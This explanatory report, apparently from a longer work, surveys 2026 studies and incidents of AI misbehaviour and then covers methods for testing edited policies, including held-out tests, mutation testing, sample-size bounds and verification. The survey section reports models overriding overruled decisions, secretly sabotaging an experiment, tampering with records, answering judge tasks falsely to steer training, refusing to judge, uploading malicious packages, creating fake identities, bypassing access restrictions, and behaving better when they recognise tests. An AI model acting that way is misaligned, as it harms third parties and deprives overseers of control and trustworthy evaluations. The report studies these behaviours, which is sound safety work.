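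More varied safety training was among the remedies that worked. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they made a very simple change to training conversations in which users make harmful requests. They left the requests alone and added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions from the developer. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the blackmail test and related tests improved faster. They don't claim that any of their methods would prevent reward hacking in a model whose training rewards it.

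### Failures found in 2026

By 2026, new Claude models easily passed the original blackmail test, so researchers looked for other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had an AI auditor put models from six companies into simulated jobs.

In one simulation, the model works as a research agent at an AI company, and the team has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models did this, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.5 made such disclosed interventions in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13. In another simulation, a company founder asks the model to clean up records that show a suspicious payment he received. Opus 4.6 tampered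 with the records in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 2, Sonnet 4.6 in none, and DeepSeek V4 in every run.

These rates show that a model can score 0% on the blackmail test and still override the people it works for. They don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted those situations to particular models.

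Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges, a role developers often give them when checking a retrained model. They showed models transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked only whether it had complied. The right answer was always no. When told that transcripts marked "non-compliant" would help train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time. When told this about transcripts marked "compliant" instead, it answered wrongly 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so Opus 4.8 was evidently choosing many of its answers for their effect on training.

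Models from other companies made this mistake much less often, but the researchers had picked transcripts about values that matter to Claude in particular, namely the welfare of AI systems and opposition to mass surveillance. The experiment also doesn't show whether teaching Claude to reason about ethics contributed to the problem. It may have, because the wrong answers came from a model acting on its own ethical judgment.

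Lynch and colleagues tried their own patch by making the prompt's definition of "non-compliant" stricter. Claude Mythos Preview then gave wrong answers 6.7% of the time, down from 85.6%. But in 75.6% of cases it now gave no valid answer, mostly because it refused to judge. Anthropic permits such refusals, and they are much better than false answers, but they would still leave a developer without a working judge. When the researchers kept the original definition and added an official option to decline, most Claude models usually took it, though Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong answer 26.7% of the time.

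In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic writes that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The audits had never included an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

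The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a separate incident in which agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its exercises. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes how Mythos 5 created false identities to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, which the programmer rejected.

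Researchers disagree about how much this reveals about the models. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The testers had switched off the usual safeguards and provided internet access. But Stokel-Walker reports that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Neither set of incidents involved a model protecting itself from a shutdown, so they are a different fault from the blackmail, one that the tests at the time did not cover.

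The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its tools. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world effects as minimal.

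The same month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of their safety training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

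### Passing by recognising the test

A retrained language model can also pass a test because it detects that it is being tested, which no software patch in the earlier studies could do in any general way. Its score may then improve even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. Let *u* be the rate at which it misbehaves when it takes the situation for real, and *v* the rate when it believes it is in a test. The tester then observes a rate of

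(1 − *r*)*u* + *rv*.

If *v* is zero, either a lower *u* or a higher *r* will reduce the observed rate. For example, if a model misbehaves 22% of the time when it suspects nothing, and training leaves *u* at 22% but teaches the model to recognise 86% of the tests, the observed rate would fall to about 3%. Training on near-copies of a test could plausibly have this effect, because the model sees thousands of examples of what such a test looks like. There is no direct evidence that this happened to Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against a simpler problem by using models whose pretraining had finished before the blackmail test became public.

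In their 2025 study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it decided it was in a test. Its answer may not have caused the difference, since the same features of a run could have influenced both the answer and the behavior. But the gap is large enough to make a low blackmail rate hard to interpret.

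Claude models now recognize tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal states during audits. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs that the model thought it was in a test were linked to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed those choices, so readers cannot tell whether the models would behave better or worse in real use.

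In March, METR's outside *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had already noted that test recognition might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, an assessment that had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more widespread than the company believes. The OpenAI researchers also point out that documents about AI behaviour might make a model better at spotting tests without improving its conduct.

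A model that suspects a test may not behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of 20 runs, and also sabotaged the most. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model may also reason that harm in a simulation does not count, in which case *v* is higher than *u* and the test makes the model look worse than it is.

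During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, although it was using the real internet. To find out whether it believed this, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its behaviour much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in replicas of the UK exercise even where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has called the situation a simulation.

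In Anthropic's replica of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may have learned more restraint, become better at telling a replica from the real internet, or both. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. When it added more safety exercises to a model's reinforcement learning, the model became less inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence on a test not used in the training. But that test is also artificial, and a model might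 recognise it.

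## Choosing held-out tests for an edited policy, and how many are needed

Four kinds of test can help someone judge an edited policy:

- The revealing test repeats the failure that prompted the edit. It shows whether the edit works in that one case.
- Regression tests repeat situations that the old policy handled well. They can catch damage, but an edit that changes nothing passes them all.
- Cause-varying tests change whatever the editor blames for the fault, in ways that the revealing test did not. They show whether the diagnosis was right and whether the edit deals with all of it.
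- Same-goal tests keep the goal and change something unconnected with the diagnosis. They can expose faults that nobody suspected.

The robot dropped the cube because it misread "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". A cause-varying test would use the same form of sentence with other objects, while a same-goal test would keep the sentence and move the camera. If the edited policy fails when the camera moves, the old policy may have had the same weakness, so the tester should run both policies on every test.

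Regression tests can preserve the error an edit is meant to fix if they treat the old output as correct. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, give the example of a calculator that subtracts instead of adding whenever the first number is 10. A tool that writes tests by recording the program's current output would require 10 + 8 to equal 2, and a correct patch would fail that test. An engineer would make the same mistake by recording an unedited policy's moves and requiring the edited policy to repeat them. It is safer to record whether the unedited policy achieved the goal and, where it did, require the edited policy to achieve it too.

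In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) tested patches without knowing the right output. They ran the old and patched programs on thousands of generated inputs and rejected a patch if it crashed or misused memory where the old program had not. This removed 321 of 427 overfitting patches, though a repair tool using the method correctly fixed only one more bug. A tester could likewise reject a robot edit that makes the gripper close before the arm has reached anything.

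### A test plan for the Pong edit

Kohler and colleagues tested their Pong edit in the normal game and in LazyEnemy, where the opponent freezes after returning the ball. The plan proposed below adds four tests, and the results in the table are predictions.

The tests should distinguish between three possibilities. The program's only fault may have been its reliance on the opponent. It may also have cut-offs, such as the 0.25 in the edited line, that suit only the usual game. Or the edit may be a workaround that uses the ball's height only while the opponent is still. Reading the program is enough to rule out the workaround, but an engineer who has edited a neural network can't rule it out that way, so the tests should be able to catch it.

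| Test | Kind | Opponent was the only fault | Cut-offs suit only the usual game | Edit is the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | regression | plays well | plays well | plays well |
| Opponent freezes | revealing | plays well | plays well | plays well |
| Opponent hidden | cause-varying | plays well | plays well | plays well |
| Opponent moves at random | cause-varying | plays well | somewhat worse | much worse |
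| Slower ball | same-goal | plays well | worse | plays well |
| Shorter paddle | same-goal | slightly worse | much worse | slightly worse |

Hiding the opponent is a weak test of this edit. The edited program never uses the opponent's position, so it will play the same whether or not the opponent is hidden. The workaround also passes if the software records a hidden opponent's height as a constant, because the opponent then appears to be still.

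A randomly moving opponent is the only one of the six tests that exposes the workaround. But such an opponent misses most balls, so the agent could win even if it played badly. The tester should therefore measure the share of incoming balls that the agent returns. The tester could instead keep the real opponent and give the program a random number in place of the opponent's height, which changes only the suspected cause.

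The ball should be slower rather than faster. The opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so a faster ball leaves it further behind. A policy that still relied on the opponent would do worse for that reason alone. A slower ball is also easier to return, so it would be hard to attribute a drop in performance to a harder game.

The paddle should be shorter, because a longer one would cover everything the old one covered and could hide errors in positioning. A shorter paddle makes the game harder for any player, so the tester needs a comparison, such as a simple hand-written program that keeps its paddle level with the ball. If the edited program loses much more than the hand-written one, its cut-offs are probably at fault.

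HackAtari, the tool that produces LazyEnemy, supplies only some of these tests. Blüml and colleagues list Pong variants with a frozen opponent, a hidden opponent, and a ball that drifts in one of four directions. The drifting-ball variants are ready-made same-goal tests, but someone would have to write the random opponent, the slower ball and the shorter paddle.

### Keeping the final tests held out

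The simplest way to keep tests held out is to divide them into practice tests and final tests before the editing starts. The engineer can run the practice tests as often as necessary, but nobody runs the final tests until the edit is finished. Abbas and Seraj froze their robot edit before scoring it on new starts. They also stored a hash of each submitted edit, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

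If the edit fails the final tests and the engineer revises it, those tests become practice tests, and the revised edit needs new ones. New random starts take almost no effort to generate in a simulator, but they only test the policy from new starting positions. Reserving whole kinds of situations is better. In the Pong plan, the engineer could use the frozen and hidden opponents while editing, and a colleague could reserve the random opponent and the slower ball for the final tests.

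Tests chosen because one policy failed them may not suit another. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses a group of policies to choose tests from a large pool, selecting for difficulty and for a spread of different situations. An edited policy from outside the group can then be evaluated on tests that were not tailored to it.

Wu and colleagues propose a five-part evidence profile for each verdict on a patch. They designed it for software, but it needs little change to fit policies. The right-hand column below contains invented entries for the random-opponent test.

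| Part of the profile | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | who wrote the test and when, and who saw it or its results during editing | a colleague wrote it before the edit, and the editor saw neither the test nor its results |
| Behavioural scope | which behaviour the test samples | returning the ball when the opponent's height gives no information |
| Oracle basis and dependence | what decides the right result, and whether it shares assumptions with the patch | share of balls returned, with a pass mark set before the edit |
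| Execution integrity | versions, number of runs, errors and skipped tests | 100 games with listed random seeds, of which two crashed |
| Label adjudication | how people settled unclear cases | two reviewers counted the crashed games as unresolved, not as passes |

Wu and colleagues don't combine the five parts into a score, because strong evidence on one does not make up for weak evidence on another. A hundred faultless games are weak evidence if the editor tuned the policy on those same games. They also recommend recording how many candidate patches the editor tried and how the editor chose between them. They have not yet measured whether different people fill in the profile consistently, or whether using it improves decisions.

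If a policy acts partly at random, the record should also state how many of its runs had to pass, because the total number of runs doesn't define a pass. Wu and colleagues cite a study that used PatchDiff to compare coding agents' patches with the developers' own. It ran each version 20 times and counted a difference only if one version passed every run and the other failed at least one.

### Testing the tests with wrong patches

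A good result means little if a bad edit would have got the same result. The tester can check this by making bad edits on purpose and running the tests on them. For the Pong program, useful ones include:

- the unedited program, which the frozen opponent should expose;
- the workaround, which the random opponent should expose;
- a version that uses the ball's height but swaps "up" and "down", which should do badly in the normal game;
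- a version that keeps the paddle still whenever the program would have used the edited line.

If the last one plays as well as the real edit, the edited line hardly matters in these games, so the good scores are not evidence that the ball's height was the right replacement.

The tests should also accept correct edits that differ from the expected one, since *SWEPatchTest* found that bug-reproducing tests often reject correct patches. Two suitable checks of this would be the program that follows the ball and the agent that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues retrained without the opponent.

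Mutation testing is the software engineering practice of planting deliberate faults. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *muPRL*. They collected real mistakes from programmers' questions and bug reports, then planted similar ones in agents' training, such as stopping it too early.

Training involves chance, so a faulty agent can do well by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore trained ten normal agents and ten faulty ones with matching random seeds. They counted a fault as caught if the tests showed a statistically significant drop in at least half of the pairs, leaving out pairs in which the faulty agent did better. They also excluded faults that would not help to compare tests, either because they were so severe that almost any test would catch them or because they made no detectable difference even in the situations the agents had trained on.

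Thomas and colleagues then compared an easy set of tests with a hard one. The easy set contained the 50 starts, out of 200 random ones, from which the normal agent stayed furthest from failure. For agents trained to land a spacecraft with PPO, a common method, the easy tests caught an average of 8% of the faulty agents and the hard tests caught 73%. For agents trained to balance a pole on a cart with another method, DQN, the easy tests caught 66% and the hard tests 71%, so the easy tests were adequate there. The comparison favours the hard tests because the researchers chose them using predictors trained on the faulty agents' own failures.

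*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) reports that tests in altered environments caught planted faults that tests in the training environment missed. This supports including cause-varying and same-goal tests rather than only running more games of the original kind.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an edited policy fails in a share *q* of situations, and a tester draws *n* situations at random. If the draws are independent, the chance that the policy passes them all is

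(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The tester can reject any value of *q* for which this chance is below 5%. The highest failure rate still compatible with *n* clean tests, at 95% confidence, is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The first row applies to the robot edit. On each of two easy tasks, the edited policy succeeded in all 16 runs, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

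The calculation still works if a test fails, but it requires more tests. To support a failure rate under 5%, the tester needs 93 tests if one fails and 124 if two fail. The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a lucky stretch.

The expression (1 − *q*)ⁿ also gives *f*, the chance that a wrong patch passes the tests, in the earlier formula for a passing patch. A wrong patch that fails in one situation in ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 tests. One that fails in one situation in a hundred has an 82% chance, so passing 20 tests does little to rule out rare failures.

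The tests also have to be independent and held out. Kintsugi won 134 of 134 games, but those games very probably guided the edits, so they can't be used to bound its failure rate. If they had been a held-out random sample, they would put the failure rate below about 2.2%.

The bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the tester sampled. Suppose a CoinRun agent completes 2,995 levels with the coin against the right-hand wall. The formula correctly puts its failure rate on such levels below 0.1%. But when Armstrong and colleagues moved the coin, their agent missed it in 41% of levels.

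A little more arithmetic shows how much distribution shift matters. Let *b* be the bound from testing, and let *s* be the share of situations in real use that are of a kind nobody tested. The policy might fail in all of those, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

(1 − *s*)*b* + *s*.

If *s* is 5%, then 299 clean tests give a bound of about 6%, and 2,995 give about 5.1%. Ten times as much testing hardly helps, because untested situations account for nearly all of the remaining risk. If a language model can recognise tests, real use may be an untested kind of situation.

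Testing more kinds of situation is therefore usually better than running thousands of tests of one kind. If the policy completes 59 tests of each of four kinds without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident, for any one kind, that the failure rate is under 5%. To be 95% confident that all four rates are under 5%, the tester needs 86 tests of each kind without a failure.

These bounds require random draws, but random draws find failures slowly. Many automatic methods instead search for starting conditions that lead to low rewards. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), such searches work poorly on well-trained agents. In the pole-balancing task, for example, every successful run earns the same reward, so the rewards don't show which successful runs came close to failing.

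Lin and colleagues' method uses human knowledge of what makes a task hard, such as a high starting speed, and tests those conditions early. It also spreads the tests out by choosing each new value to be as far as possible from the nearest one already tried. If a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next value is 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that is 0.5. The spread matters because an agent can succeed at a hard version of a task and fail at an easier one. Lin and colleagues report that the method reduced the testing needed by more than half compared with random testing.

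Tests picked by a search are not a random sample, so a clean result on them can't be used to estimate the edited policy's failure rate. It is sensible to search for failures while editing and then draw the final tests at random.

### Comparing the edited policy with the old one

Most policies fail some of the time, so it is often unrealistic to expect a long run without failures. The robot edit clearly succeeded, yet the edited policy still failed in 22 of 128 runs. For such policies, it is more practical to test whether the edited version does better than the old one.

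The best way to compare the original and edited policies is to run both from the same starts. In each pair of runs, both succeed, both fail, the edit fixes a failure, or it breaks a success. McNemar's test ignores pairs with matching outcomes. Like the simplest check in *SAGE*, it treats each remaining pair as a fair coin toss, but it calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in either direction.

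The strength of the evidence that an edit helped depends on how many runs it fixed and how many it broke, not just on the total successes. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 20 of 64 runs and the new one in 30. If the edit fixed 10 runs and broke none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time. If it fixed 25 and broke 15, the probability is 15%, so the evidence of any improvement is weak.

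Someone who tests many edits will find one that looks good by luck, so the standard of evidence should rise with the number of edits tested. In Abbas and Seraj's study, one of the seven blind editors submitted an edit that fixed 22 runs and broke 6, which gives a p-value of about 0.4%. Abbas and Seraj multiplied this by seven to correct for the seven tasks, and the result, 2.6%, is still below the usual 5% threshold.

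The same policy can produce different results from the same starting positions. Abbas and Seraj ran the unedited robot policy twice from the same 16 starts on a task with a box of butter, and it succeeded 14 times in the first set of runs and 8 times in the second. Six starts went from success to failure and none went the other way, a difference with a p-value of 0.031 on McNemar's test. If the second set had come from an edit that changed nothing, the edit would have been judged harmful at the usual 5% threshold.

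Two runs of the same edited policy disagreed in 28% of pairs, and in some comparisons of unchanged weights, runs disagreed in 45% to 58% of pairs. A suggested explanation is that the simulator's graphics processors may not repeat a calculation exactly, and that small differences grow because the policy commits to 15 steps of movement at a time.

For planning, Abbas and Seraj assume that about 30% of pairs will have different outcomes. Let *d* be this share and *n* the number of pairs. The smallest change in success rate that a test will detect four times in five, at the usual 5% level, is about

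2.8 × √(*d*/*n*).

| Pairs of runs | Smallest change reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 27 percentage points |
| 64 | about 19 points |
| 128 | about 14 points |
| 256 | about 10 points |

Halving the detectable change takes four times as many runs. By the same formula, detecting a five-point change would take about 940 pairs. If 50% of the pairs differed instead of 30%, a test with 32 pairs would reliably detect only changes of 35 points or more.

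These figures matter most for regression tests. A test with 32 pairs would fail to detect an edit that lowered success by 15 points about two times in three, so finding "no significant difference" is poor evidence that an edit is harmless. Someone who wants to claim that an edit does no harm should first decide how large a loss would be acceptable, then collect enough pairs to detect a loss of that size.

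Abbas and Seraj also took precautions that other testers could copy. They reran the unedited policy against itself to measure the noise, switched the order in which the old and new policies ran halfway through the held-out tests, and used their random edit of the same size as a further control. An agent like Kintsugi's, which follows fixed rules in a text game, needs fewer of these precautions. If a rerun of the old rules gives identical results, any change after an edit is due to the edit.

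### What coverage means for a policy

Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests execute. The same measure works for a policy written as a program. The Pong program makes six checks that lead to seven outcomes, and a tester can count how often each outcome occurs. If neither outcome of the edited line ever occurs, the games have not tested the edit.

Full coverage is still weak evidence, since a test can execute a line without checking its result. For the Pong edit, it is more useful to count how often the old and new versions of the line choose different moves.

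If each height is rescaled by its own average and standard deviation, as assumed earlier, the two heights differ by about 0.07 on average in normal Pong. If they also follow a bell curve, a rough estimate is that they fall on opposite sides of the 0.25 cut-off in about 3% of situations. The edit makes no immediate difference in the other 97%, so normal games can execute the edited line thousands of times but test the edit only occasionally.

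Because a neural network has no lines of code to count, researchers have instead measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active during testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes versions for reinforcement learning that add up activity over many episodes. Researchers also measure how much of the range of possible actions the tests have produced.

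High neuron coverage gives little reason to think a policy works, because activating a unit, like executing a line of code, doesn't show that the resulting action was right. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of two networks in a simple game about driving a car up a hill, in which high neuron coverage was not related to high reward. The study covered only that game and didn't directly test whether greater coverage helps find faults.

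Counting the situations a policy visits is probably more useful. In Pong, a tester could group situations by the ball's height, speed and direction and by the opponent's position, then look for combinations that never came up. The count should use games played by the edited policy, because an edit can lead it into situations the old one never reached.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of how much the choice of situations matters, though for training data instead of tests. An agent moves around a grid of 100 squares. A record of 5,000 episodes of random movement contained too little data about some of the situations that mattered for a new policy, so the result of the check was a recommendation not to rely on that policy. Adding 200 episodes that mostly followed the new policy, with some random moves, filled the gaps far more efficiently than another 5,000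 random episodes would have.

### Proof as an alternative to sampling

For small policies, a proof can replace a sample, and the simplest proof is to try every case. The Taxi game has 300 possible starting positions, so if neither the policy nor the game involves chance, 300 runs give the exact failure rate.

Formal verification extends this to sets of situations too large to list. A program represents the policy and the rules of its environment as mathematical statements, then searches the set for a situation that violates a stated property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the set.

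Decision trees suit this method because each path through a tree is a short list of inequalities. Kohler and colleagues mention VIPER, an earlier method that turns neural networks into trees for verification, but object that its trees can become too large for people to follow. Size matters less when a computer checks the proof. Verification becomes much harder for large networks. The robot policy works from camera images, and nobody has a practical way to state "the cube is in the bowl" for every possible image.

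Choosing the right property is hard even for a small program. It is easy to prove that the edited Pong program never uses the opponent's position, but a program that never moves its paddle has the same property. A verifier that required the paddle never to move away from the ball would reject a policy that plays well. The Pong program scored 15.5 with a rule that moves the paddle up when the paddle is already well above the ball and the ball is at the far left.

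People want the paddle to be in the right place whenever the ball arrives. Proving that a program achieves this requires an exact description of how the ball bounces and how fast the paddle moves. Kohler and colleagues also used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the chosen one. It may be that no program can return every ball in that version, so the proof would have to be about the probability of returning the ball.

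A proof can also cover too few situations, just as a set of tests can. "The agent takes the coin" is the correct property for CoinRun. But if the verifier were run only on levels with the coin against the right-hand wall, it could prove this property for an agent that had only learned to run right.
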